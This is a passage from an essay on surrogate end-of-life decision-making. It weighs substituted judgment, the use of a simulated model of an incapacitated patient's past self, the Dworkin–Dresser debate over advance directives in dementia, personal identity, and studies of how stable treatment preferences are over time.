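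The question also leaves open the patient's beliefs, values, commitments and mood. Broström considers several ways to fill them in: she could be imagined as she was when last competent, as she was at her most capable, deciding as she characteristically would have, or deciding under better conditions than real patients have. These can give different answers, and the phrase "if she were competent" does not specify which to use. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, conclude that this gap threatens the intelligibility of the standard.

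Phillips and Wendler give the best reply, arguing that "What would she choose?" is only a rule of thumb for promoting the life the patient valued for herself. The rule usually works because people usually choose in line with what they value. When it fails, the surrogate should promote the life the patient valued, even if she would have chosen differently. For example, a patient who regularly misjudged probabilities would probably have misunderstood the risks of this treatment too, but his surrogate doesn't show him respect by repeating the mistake.

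This gives a principled way to fill many of the gaps. Phillips and Wendler describe a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions, ignored their interests and always apologised afterwards. A faithful prediction would include the anger, but the surrogate should leave it out because the man regretted it.

Their reply doesn't settle every case. Ruth valued talking with her family, and she also seems to have valued enduring a great deal to stay alive. As far as anyone knows she disowned neither value, so her daughter can't decide which should take priority by appealing to the life Ruth endorsed. Phillips and Wendler accept that several options may fit a patient's values equally well. But their claim that their approach is not a matter of counterfactuals seems too strong. If nobody knows whether a patient regretted his fear of needles, his surrogate will have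 to ask what he would have said about it.

Broström's own, more radical solution is that the point of asking what a patient would have decided may be to show respect for her as a person with her own outlook. The surrogate must avoid disrespectful ways of imagining her but need not fix every detail, and an honest mistake about her answer does her no harm in itself. He admits that this is more plausible for a patient in a permanent vegetative state than for one who may regain capacity. Ruth has a chance of recovering enough to learn what her daughter decided, and she might care very much whether her daughter got it right. Broström's view also gives little reason to build a predictor, since a predictor's main advantage is its accuracy.

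If Phillips and Wendler are right, Ruth's daughter would do better to start by asking what mattered to Ruth and how each option would serve it than by asking the simulated Ruth for a verdict. She can then treat any verdict as a summary to check against those reasons.

### The settings to fix

Whoever puts the question to a simulated Ruth has to settle at least the following:

- **The date of the self.** The last day on which Ruth was capable is a natural default, but the woman who wrote the email was 58, and the choice needs an argument of its own.
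- **The facts she receives.** She needs the diagnosis, the 25% chance of speaking with her family again, and some account of the treatment and of the care she would need afterwards. *Substituted Decision Making and the Dispositional Choice Account* asks for much more. It imagines a patient who is also fully aware of what living with each likely outcome would be like. Ruth's emails cannot supply that awareness, because she never lived without speech. The model's builders would have to write it in, and the answer would then be partly theirs.
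- **Mood and pain.** A calm Ruth is usually a better guide than a terrified one, for the reason that applied to the angry man. But pain that the treatment will cause is a fact about the treatment, and she should hear about it even if the simulation leaves her comfortable while she thinks.
- **The burden on her family.** Some critics complain that substituted judgment ignores relatives. Phillips and Wendler point out that a patient who would have switched off her own ventilator might still not want someone she loves to carry the guilt of doing it. The simulated Ruth therefore needs to know that her daughter is the one deciding. On their view, the daughter's interests then count as far as Ruth cared about them.
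- **The answers she may give.** Ruth might have said "I don't know", "try for a while and then stop" or "let my daughter decide". Leaving it to her daughter could be the firmest view she held on the whole subject. A model that can output only "yes" or "no" would turn it into an opinion about ventilators that she never had.

A model is faulty if it gives contradictory answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, but even a perfect model should give different answers to phrasings that mean different things. How long the simulated Ruth gets to reflect is another setting, and it raises separate problems.

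### Ruth's answer under three wordings

Suppose we know exactly what Ruth cared about, and the model captures it perfectly. She would put up with almost anything for a real chance of talking with her family again, but she dreaded lingering for years without speech. Nothing about Ruth changes from one row to the next.

| Question to the model | The situation it describes | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
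| "If you could decide for yourself today, would you want treatment to continue?" | She can communicate again | Yes |
| "Before your stroke, did you want doctors to keep you alive if you could never talk again?" | She has lost her speech for good | No |
| "You can't communicate. You have a 25% chance of speaking with your family again, and your daughter must decide. What should she do?" | Her actual condition | Continue for some weeks, then stop if there is no progress |

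Someone who reads only the "yes" or only the "no" would be confident and badly mistaken about what Ruth wanted. The "yes" comes from a woman who has already regained what she feared losing. The "no" is sincere, but it is a response to a question about permanent loss, and Ruth's doctors have not told her daughter that the loss is permanent.

The advice wording is the best of these for Ruth, mainly because it describes her real situation and lets her give a conditional answer. It should not always come first. If she had considered a stroke with a one-in-four chance of recovery and told her doctor what she wanted, her daughter should start from that, because it would be Ruth's own view. The question about her earlier preference fails here because the email, the closest record of one, concerns a different condition.

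### When no fact settles the answer

Even a well-worded question may have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* discusses whether, if the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French. Neither change seems smaller. Lewis held that in such a tie neither counterfactual is true. Stalnaker held that one or the other is true on each precise definition of which possible world is most similar to ours, but that nothing determines which definition is right.

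The clearest medical example is John Storar, a patient who never had capacity. He was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and was dying of bladder cancer. His mother asked a court to stop his blood transfusions, and the trial judge agreed, reasoning in part that Storar would have preferred this if he had been able to decide. Nagasawa objects that nobody can identify the nearest possible world in which Storar is competent, or say what he would be like there. New York's highest court also found the question unrealistic, citing an expert who had compared it to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

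Ruth's past gives her daughter far more to go on. But Ruth could still be so evenly divided that she would say yes after a good night's sleep and no after a bad one. Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making*, argues that we often can't get determinate answers, and that substituted judgment, understood through counterfactuals, is therefore not an adequate standard. This goes too far, because a standard can be useful for some patients even if it gives no result for others. Fox's answer, for example, was fairly clear once the court had the right question.

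Ties make the hospital's default rule important. One hospital might continue treatment only if Ruth would have agreed to it, and another might continue unless she would have refused. On Lewis's view, if she is exactly balanced, "she would have agreed" and "she would have refused" are both false, so the first hospital stops the ventilator and the second keeps it running. A theory of counterfactuals cannot show which rule is better, so the hospital has to defend its rule on other grounds.

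A model's percentages can hide whether Ruth would have had a clear answer. If a simulated Ruth answers "yes" in 55 runs out of 100, the model may have too little information about her, and more of her letters might help. Or the model may represent her accurately, and she could have decided either way, in which case more letters will not produce a clear answer. The daughter needs to know which it is, and a model that can reply "no clear answer" and set out the considerations on each side is more useful to her than one that always gives the likelier answer.

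Under the orthodox order, the surrogate then turns to best interests, but she can still use what she knows about the patient's values. Ruth's daughter can first rule out anything that clearly conflicts with what her mother valued, such as years on a ventilator with no prospect of speech. If a trial of treatment and stopping now both remain, she can choose between them by asking which is better for Ruth as she is now. Phillips and Wendler suggest that learning there isn't always a single correct decision may ease the burden on surrogates.

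## Choosing which past self to ask

However Ruth's daughter words the question, she has to choose which past version of her mother to ask. Ruth might have answered differently at 58 than at 69, though she was able to decide for herself at both ages. Philosophers have written more about a starker conflict, in which a person capable of deciding refuses to be kept alive in some condition but later seems to enjoy her life in that condition.

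### Margo

*Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells Andrew Firlik's account of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he met while he was a medical student. Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

Ronald Dworkin, who had dismissed hypothetical contracts twenty years earlier, discussed her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagined that Margo, while fully capable, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needed such treatment. He concluded that her doctors should follow the directive, both out of respect for her autonomy and for her own good.

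Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that we let capable people make choices that are bad for them so that they can shape their lives by their own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we let smokers smoke even when they agree that they would be better off stopping. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life by her own values, so Dworkin concludes that her last capable decision about how her life should go still stands, a principle he calls precedent autonomy.

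Dworkin argues that a decision made while competent stands unless the person changes his mind while competent. He tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it. If the man begs while lucid, Dworkin would give him the blood, because he is still in charge of his life and has changed his mind. If an accident has deranged the man, and he will recover and be appalled to learn that he had a transfusion, Dworkin would withhold it. The man wants the blood just as much in both cases, so his present wish can't explain the difference. His later regret can't explain it either, because Dworkin would still treat a lucid man who was certain to regret it the next day.

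Dworkin admits that this has harsh consequences. Doctors may find they cannot refuse a patient with dementia who pleads to live, and they may have good reasons not to refuse, but on his view complying would violate the patient's autonomy.

His argument about Margo's own good depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. An experiential interest is an interest in enjoying something, such as an afternoon in the garden. A critical interest concerns what a person judges to make her life good, such as her child's success, and it can be satisfied without her knowing. The argument then runs:

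1. Critical interests matter more than experiential interests to how well a person's life goes.
2. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests.
3. The critical interests she formed earlier are still hers, and doctors can satisfy them even though she no longer understands them.
4. Her directive expresses a critical interest in not living on with dementia.
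5. So it is better for her, overall, if her doctors let her die.

In his 1986 essay, Dworkin rules out most appeals to a simulated past self, though he might seem a natural supporter of them. He insists that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about circumstances like the patient's present ones. It is not enough that refusing treatment would fit her habits better than accepting it, because autonomy is meant to let her construct her own life, not to let others construct the one they find most consistent. He allows guesses about what she would have wanted only as evidence of her best interests. On his account, if Margo had never signed anything, a simulation of her that refused treatment would have no authority.

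Dworkin also requires more than incapacity for a single decision. He would defer to the past self only when the patient has lost the general capacity to run her life by values she recognises. A patient may still have that capacity even if she can't weigh up a complicated operation.

### Dresser's objections

The law professor Rebecca Dresser had challenged the authority of past preferences before *Life's Dominion* appeared. Her *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986) argues that people revise their idea of a life worth living as their health changes, but a patient who has lost capacity can no longer update her decisions to match. The patient also no longer values having decided for herself, so honouring her earlier decision doesn't benefit her and may harm her. Dresser would have surrogates consider the patient's current interests.

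Dresser's standard does not always favour treatment. She also considers a patient who once demanded everything medicine could offer but now finds the treatment a heavy burden, and her standard would let doctors stop it.

Dworkin answers that past interests can still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sailor who cared about his beautiful wooden boat. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he has died. But preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas satisfying Margo's old interest would take away the life she is enjoying. The example shows that a past interest can count for something, but not that it outweighs a present one.

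Dworkin and Dresser do agree in criticizing one real court decision. Earle Spring, a 78-year-old with dementia, needed dialysis and sometimes resisted it so strongly that staff had to sedate him. In 1980, a Massachusetts court allowed his family to stop the treatment, reasoning that he would have refused it if competent. Dresser points out that the judges had no clear evidence of this, that Spring had gone along with dialysis while he was apparently still competent, and that, according to press reports, he had told his nurses he wanted to live. Dworkin cites the decision as an example of judges confusing a guess about a patient's wishes with a decision the patient had made. A simulation of Spring would have given the court a better-informed guess, but Dworkin's complaint would still apply.

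A simulation could fix some of the faults Dresser lists in directives. A directive signed years ago contains nothing about current therapies or the patient's actual prognosis, and the patient may never have discussed it with a doctor. A simulated Margo could learn the prognosis and answer questions about her reasons. But a simulation could not fix the fault that troubles Dresser most, which is that the patient may no longer hold the values she held when she signed. A more accurate simulation would reproduce those earlier values more faithfully.

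Dresser later reached a more limited conclusion. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that society's duties to people with disabilities support limits on what a directive can require.

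Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, attacks the third step of Dworkin's argument about Margo's good. Her invented patient, Rupina, knew when she refused future treatment that some people with dementia are content. Rupina is now content herself, still cares about many things, and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks that antibiotics would be best for Rupina if she caught pneumonia. Rupina's authority to decide does not show that her decision was good for her, since people often get what they freely chose and find they are no better off. Hawkins takes no position on whether doctors should follow the directive anyway out of respect for autonomy. She also warns that many people with Alzheimer's are frequently frightened or anxious, so contented patients like Rupina and Margo are not typical.

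If Hawkins and Dworkin are both right, a simulation of Margo's past self should have very little influence on her care. If she left no directive, Dworkin would count the simulation's answer only towards her best interests, and Hawkins denies that past desires determine those interests. Enoch's concern for nonalienation gives another reason to consult the simulation, since doctors can respect a person's deep commitments even if she never made a decision. But the Christian Scientist in his example is only unconscious and would still have her faith if she woke up, whereas Margo may have lost the commitments that a simulation would express.

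### Valuing things with dementia

Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) is the best reply to Dworkin for patients in the earlier and middle stages of dementia. She disputes his claims that such patients can no longer form critical interests and have lost all capacity for autonomy. She thinks many of them still value things and don't merely want them.

As Carter summarises her account, people who value something think they are right to value it, tie it to their self-worth and care about achieving it apart from how it feels. A woman with dementia might insist on helping to clear the table even if she has forgotten where the plates go. She still values being useful if she thinks that people ought to help, would be ashamed to sit idle, and would not be satisfied by a pill that gave her the feeling of having helped.

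Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities that dementia can separate: having values and acting on them in a complicated world. Jaworska thinks having values matters more, because other people can help a patient act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who once prized independence above everything and did not want to live with Alzheimer's. She no longer cares about independence but still values her family. In Jaworska's view, valuing her family gives the patient an important interest in living, and her surrogate should act on that interest.

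A simulation of the earlier woman would therefore be the wrong authority on whether to treat her, because it would base its answer on her former commitment to independence. It might still help staff act on her current values, for instance by helping them work out which relatives she was closest to, but they would have to learn what those values are by spending time with her. It is hard to tell from Firlik's description whether Margo herself values anything in Jaworska's sense, because someone might paint the same picture every day out of conviction, pleasure or habit.

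A defender of Dworkin could answer that a patient's present values are not really hers. Carter compares this to discounting values that someone expresses under a hallucinogenic drug, but she rejects the comparison because she doubts that authentic values must fit a coherent life story. People often drop old values without betraying themselves. At eighteen, Carter was certain that her life would be incomplete without a career in music, but she later gave up the idea, partly because she realized her band was bad.

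Carter instead adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, on which a preference is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo cannot reflect in this way, so someone has to do it for her. Carter argues that this person should imagine the present Margo with the ability to reflect, rather than the earlier Margo, who had never lived with dementia. Because Margo is so steadily content, Carter expects this imagined Margo to stand by her present life and reject the directive.

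This has the same problem as the phrase "if she were competent". If Margo could reflect, she might start caring again about the shape of her whole life. Carter admits this is conceivable but calls it irrelevant, because Margo will always have dementia. But Margo will never regain the power to reflect either, and Carter has already imagined her with it. Carter can't easily use the thought experiment to support treatment while ignoring the part that might not.

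Carter's advice about the reasons behind a directive is more useful. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia, and also because resuscitation is violent and unlikely to work on a frail person. Her contentment undermines the first reason, but it doesn't suggest that she has stopped minding pain, so Carter would still follow the refusal. Anyone who consults a simulated past self could likewise ask for its reasons and check which ones the patient's present behaviour contradicts.

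### Whether the past self is someone else

All of this assumes that the woman who signed the directive and the woman with dementia are the same person. Derek Parfit's work on personal identity puts that in doubt. On the account Dresser takes from him, a person is connected over time by memories, intentions, beliefs and desires that persist or lead into one another, and these psychological connections come in degrees. Dresser argues that if almost none remain between the earlier and the present Margo, the earlier woman has no more right than anyone else to decide what happens to the present one.

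According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, Dresser was the first to formulate this objection to directives, that one person would be controlling the life of another. Allen Buchanan named it "the slavery argument", and David DeGrazia named it "the someone-else problem".

Dresser retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. Years later he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that this older man cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Dresser asks why a promise to someone who no longer exists should override the strong interests of her present husband.

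In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988), Buchanan takes a compromise position. He argues that permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person, which would leave no new person whose rights the directive could violate. Buchanan and Dan Brock later developed this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that it would be wrong to let one person control another, but that someone replaced by a nonperson keeps "something like a property right" over that successor, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses.

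The reply is convincing for a permanently unconscious patient, but much less so for Margo, who, unlike a corpse, can enjoy painting. If she is still a person, Buchanan and Brock's own reasoning protects her from an earlier person's directive. If she isn't, she is still a conscious being with something to lose, and it is not at all clear that anyone could own the right to decide whether she lives.

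Eric Olson responds by denying that identity depends on psychology. He argues that we are human animals, and that each of us persists for as long as the organism lives, whether or not it thinks. On this view, the present Margo is the woman who signed the directive. That removes the worry that someone else signed it, but leaves open how much authority she had over her later life. It also doesn't help Ruth's daughter choose a date, because Ruth was the same organism at 58 and at 69.

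Jeff McMahan's view falls between these. He accepts that a person survives dementia but thinks self-interested concern for one's future should weaken as the psychological connections to it weaken. He still gives priority to the earlier self in a case like Margo's, partly because her capable years were the longer and more unified part of her life. Weaker connections between the two selves therefore do not automatically favour the present one.

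Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, tries to defend advance decisions even if Parfit is right about psychology. She argues that doctors and patients have something like a contract. Doctors offer care, patients accept it on certain terms, and each side gets something in return. When a capable patient writes an advance decision, she sets terms that bind her doctors after she loses capacity. Similarly, a life insurance company has to pay even though the person who bought the policy is gone.

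Dowie's opponents will ask how a contract can apply to someone who never agreed to it. Dowie answers that a patient keeps her social and legal identity, which depends partly on her having the same body. Dowie also draws on Marya Schechtman's view that people with dementia still live the life of a person because they keep their place among other people and institutions.

Treating a directive as a contract explains well why doctors cannot ignore it merely because they disagree with it. But life insurance is a poor model for Margo, because it pays out when the insured person can no longer be harmed. Dowie tries to make Margo's happiness seem less important by imagining her screaming all day, and by pointing out that dementia gets worse. Both are reasons to reconsider what is good for Margo, and they would count even if she had never signed a directive.

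The contract argument also doesn't support using a simulation of Ruth, because she made no advance decision and so set no terms for her doctors to follow.

### What the earlier self could not know

Even if the earlier Margo was the same person and had every right to decide, she may have been badly placed to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it gives people knowledge they could not have had beforehand, changes what they care about, or both. Her best-known example is having a child. People can't know what it will be like for them until they have done it, and it may change the values they would have used to judge it.

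Emily Walsh has argued that dementia is a transformation of this kind because it changes how people see themselves. Severe paralysis or the loss of speech may be another. The earlier self could read about the condition and still lack the knowledge that comes only from living with it.

People with disabilities often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 people with disabilities. More than half of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because most outsiders assume that such lives go badly.

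A 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues is closer to Ruth's case. It covered people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and usually communicate by moving their eyes. Of the 65 whose answers the researchers analysed, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier.

One explanation for the gap is that healthy people picture the loss and overlook how much they would adapt and how much of ordinary life would remain. Another is that people with disabilities use the rating scale differently, so that "good" means good considering what has happened. The locked-in survey was also limited to members of a patients' association, many of whom did not reply, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to answer. These doubts make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't justify treating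 the outsider's rating as the correct one.

The survey weakens the case for relying on the email Ruth wrote at 58, because she was describing life without speech from the outside. But the respondents could communicate, and dissatisfaction with their recovery of speech was one of the factors associated with unhappiness. Someone can also be happy with her life and still not want doctors to prolong it by every means. More than half of the respondents said they would not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

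A simulated Ruth should therefore hear how people in her likely condition rate their lives. That would correct a mistaken forecast of what her life would be like, but not settle a conflict of values. Rupina already knew that she might be content living with dementia and refused treatment anyway.

### Which Ruth to ask

The usual choice is the last capable self, the person as she was just before she lost capacity. While people can decide for themselves, their latest decision replaces earlier ones, and it would be odd to restore the earlier ones as soon as they no longer can. Ruth was entitled to change her mind after writing the email. The last capable self has also had the most time to learn from illness, and is usually the past self most closely connected psychologically to the patient. Researchers have measured how often people change their minds about treatment, and the more often they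 do, the stronger the case for asking the last capable self.

Asking the person's self from the last day of capacity works well for a sudden stroke, since Ruth was presumably still herself the day before. In Alzheimer's disease there may be no clear last day, and a person close to losing capacity may already be confused, depressed or frightened by the diagnosis.

That is a reason to ask the most settled self instead, the one with the values she held steadily over many years. Dworkin's emphasis on a life with its own coherent character supports this choice, which also guards against giving too much weight to one bad month. But values can also stay stable because of habit or lack of experience. Carter points out that a white supremacist who gives up his ideology after learning more has lost nothing of value. Choosing the settled self over a later, capable one would hold the patient, like Parfit's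 Russian, to abandoned ideals. It is safer to use settled values to interpret the last capable self than to overrule her.

One could also consult several of a person's selves together. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that someone facing a choice that will change her values should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves. She should give weight to her future selves because they will live with the result, and perhaps to her past selves because they made sacrifices for her. Her present self may count for somewhat more. Pettigrew was writing about choices such as whether to adopt a child, where the person deciding can set the weights herself.

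Ruth cannot set the weights given to her past selves, and those weights can decide the outcome. Suppose we score her support for continuing treatment from −10 to +10, and she scores −6 at age 58 and +4 at 69. With equal weights the average is −1, and treatment stops. If the later Ruth counts double, the average is (−6 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3, or about +0.7, and treatment continues. However, it isn't clear that anyone could put two selves with different values on one scale.

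A model trained on everything Ruth ever wrote would combine her past selves in a similar way, without anyone deciding how much each should count. If she sent thousands of emails in her fifties and few in her last years, the simulation might mostly reflect her younger self, even if her daughter believed she was consulting the Ruth of last month.

Pettigrew's proposal is more useful as a reminder of whose interests are at stake. It includes Ruth's possible future selves: she may speak again, or she may live on without speech. No records show what either future self would want. Her daughter can ask what each would probably want without treating an average of their answers as her mother's view.

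The best starting point is probably Ruth as she was the day before the stroke, who could be asked whether she still agreed with her email and why. If simulations of her at 58 and 69 gave different answers, her daughter should see both answers and the reasons for them. The difference might mean that Ruth had changed her mind, or only that her email and her treatment raised different questions.

The daughter of someone like Margo would need to be more cautious about consulting any past self. If her mother had signed nothing and was plainly enjoying her days, the daughter would be weighing a simulated refusal, based on a guess about values her mother had lost, against enjoyment she could see.

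## How much treatment preferences change over time

Ruth's daughter would most like to ask Ruth as she was the day before her stroke, but Ruth left no record from that day. The email is thirteen years old, and the decision to accept hard treatment is two years old. Whether they still reflect what she would want depends on how often people change their minds about treatment and what those changes mean.

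### How often answers change

The newest and least reassuring review is *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025). It covers 25 studies, with 5,711 patients in total, in which researchers asked seriously ill patients at least twice about the care they wanted near the end of life. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed an answer. The reviewers concluded that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they are needed, rather than rely on wishes recorded in advance.

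An older review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014), found preferences to be much more stable. Of the 59 studies it identified, 24 had usable figures, and in 17 of those 24, more than 70% of preferences were stable.

The reviews disagree less than they seem to. In the newer review, Murali and colleagues counted even a single change as instability and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the share of people whose preferences stayed the same or the share of individual preferences that did. A woman who answers ten questions twice and changes one answer has kept 90% of her preferences, but Murali and colleagues could still count her as unstable. They also looked only at seriously ill people, and nearly half of their studies asked patients more than twice.

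Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each additional round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing an answer, while the length of the study had no detectable effect. Fifteen studies are too few to settle much, and the reviewers call the analysis exploratory, but arithmetic shows why the number of rounds could matter. Suppose a patient's wishes never change, but one time in ten she gives the opposite of her settled answer because she is tired or misreads the question. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers differ. If they ask her seven times, the most in any study in the review, there is a 52% chance that she changes her answer at least once. A study could therefore class more than half its patients as unstable even if none had changed what they valued.

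The best long-run figures come from a nationally representative study of older Americans. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers that about 600 people gave in 2012 and 2018. Participants said whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were at the end of their lives and severely disabled, or in severe pain. In 2018, 86% gave the same answer as before about disability, and 76% gave the same answer about pain.

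These percentages overstate how stable preferences were, because most people refused treatment in both years. In the wider sample, about 16% wanted treatment in the disability scenario and 27% in the pain scenario. If everyone had answered at random in those proportions, about 73% of the disability answers and 60% of the pain answers would still have matched.

Refusals were much more stable than acceptances. Among people who refused treatment in 2012, 92% gave the same answer about disability six years later, and 86% did so about pain. If the people Skolarus and colleagues followed split in roughly the same way as the wider sample, only about half of those who first wanted treatment still wanted it. Auriemma and colleagues also found that preferences to forgo treatment were generally more stable. This could happen even if people hold refusals no more firmly than acceptances. When most people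 refuse, some of the few who accept on a given day actually prefer to refuse but answered by mistake, and they will probably refuse next time.

Answers can also change within weeks. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, interviewed 104 patients whose oncologists expected them to live six months at most. Asked whether they would put prolonging life or comfort first, the patients split almost evenly. After one month, 81% gave the same answer. Over the whole follow-up, 68% never changed, though only 44 patients stayed in the study for the full three months. Those who changed their answers showed no consistent shift towards either comfort or longer life.

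The adjectives in this literature are worth checking against the numbers. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites a study by Campos and colleagues as evidence of "considerable shifts" in what patients wanted. Murali and colleagues cite the same study as finding that fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals over six years.

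### Three reasons for a different answer

A person may answer differently the second time for at least three reasons:

- **Random inconsistency.** Nothing she cares about has changed, but she was distracted, in a bad mood or never had a settled view.
- **A response to new facts.** Her values are the same, but she has learned something about the illness or the treatment.
- **A change of values.** She now cares about different things, or cares about the same things in a different order.

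Only a change of values can be value drift, which means that the earlier self did not choose the change or would not endorse it. Ruth's daughter should respond differently to each kind of change. If her mother's answers varied at random, the latest is no better a guide than the others, and she should consider them all together. If Ruth had learned something new, her earlier values still apply, and the daughter should work out what they imply given the new facts. A later record should replace an earlier one only if Ruth's values changed.

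Frequent changes of mind strengthen the case for asking the last capable self only if they are real changes. If they are mostly noise, ten years of Ruth's letters may be a better guide to what she wanted last month than the last thing she said.

Noise is probably common. In experiments with hypothetical scenarios, people were more likely to refuse life-sustaining treatment when refusal was the default on the form than when they had to choose it actively. A preference that depends on the default is probably not deep. Mood also affects these choices. In *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, researchers put participants in a good or bad mood, asked which treatments they would want in situations such as a coma, and repeated the exercise four weeks later. People in a bad mood at the second session changed more of their decisions.

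Preferences can change when people learn new facts, and the clearest examples concern resuscitation. *Older patients and intensive care* describes research by Hui and colleagues in which participants often overestimated how well resuscitation works, and a meaningful minority changed their preference after learning the realistic outcomes. Those who changed their minds may have valued life as much as before. Mistaken beliefs can also change preferences. In one of the trials that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive care.

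Changes in values are the hardest to demonstrate, because most researchers ask about treatments and not about what patients care about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* is an exception. It recorded how important six goals were to frail older people, who were asked three times over 24 weeks. At least 80% of participants gave stable ratings for each of five goals, including comfort, independence and support for the people close to them, but only 61% did for extending life. This suggests that people's wishes about how long to live are less stable than their other goals for the time they have left. Murali and colleagues, however, found no overall difference in stability between broad goals and specific treatment preferences.

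In research by Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues, which a US government agency summarised in *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, older adults rated various states of health as better or worse than death. Their judgments became less stable as the time between interviews grew. Random variation can't fully explain this, because it would make answers differ as often after a month as after ten years. People may have learned new facts or changed their values, but the ratings alone do not show which.

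### What nobody knows about the causes

Knowing which events change people's minds would help Ruth's daughter, who could then check whether any had happened to her mother since the email. But the evidence is mixed. Across nine studies, Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preference. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people in Granada for 18 months, and 86% kept their preferences. Illness and the death of a relative affected preferences, but a stay in hospital did not. The newer studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed suggest that health, mood and understanding of the prognosis affect preferences, though often without showing in which direction.

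In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 39 original studies of how or why older people's preferences change. Of these, 33 looked into causes in some way, but only 15 tested statistically whether particular factors were associated with change, and only seven asked participants why their preferences had changed or stayed the same. More than half of the preferences measured were about treatments, and only four of the 48 measurements concerned general goals of care. Only two studies set out to recruit people over 80, and in the studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white.

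Many participants were also living in the community and not facing such decisions. The research is therefore much better evidence of how healthy older people answer questions about ventilators and feeding tubes than of whether someone like Ruth still wants what she wanted at 58.

### Patterns that mislead

One study suggests that the most recent record of a patient's wishes can be a poor guide if it was made soon after a stay in hospital. Researchers interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart, about whether they would want four life-sustaining treatments in four serious illnesses. During the study, 88 of them spent more than 48 hours in hospital, and the researchers interviewed these people again about two weeks after they went home. They wanted less treatment than they had before going into hospital, but by the next annual interview, several months later, their wishes had almost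 returned to their earlier level.

The dip was larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments. Because it was temporary, it looks much more like a reaction to being ill than a lasting change of values. If one of those patients had lost capacity a month after leaving hospital, a surrogate using the latest record would have relied on preferences from an unusually low point. Many people also first have to discuss their treatment preferences in hospital, so records from these weeks may be overrepresented.

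A patient's own account of her past views is not much more reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills* describes research in which a team including the psychologists Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus asked 401 people over 65 about life-sustaining treatment, and asked them again a year later. About a third had changed their minds, and most of them did not realise it. Outside medicine, people can also misjudge how their preferences have changed. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, a 13-year study, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less.

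In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed more than 5,700 Dutch people who had an advance directive. Every 18 months, they asked participants who had been through an event such as an illness or a bereavement whether their preferences had changed. About 97% said their views were the same or stronger. But people who don't notice that they have changed their minds will report no change, and the researchers accept that their method may overstate stability. The participants had also joined associations with strong positions on the end of life, so some of them may really have had unusually stable preferences.

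People may also underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion* (2013), asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, or would change over the next. At every age, people remembered a good deal of change but expected little more. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves and did not measure actual change.

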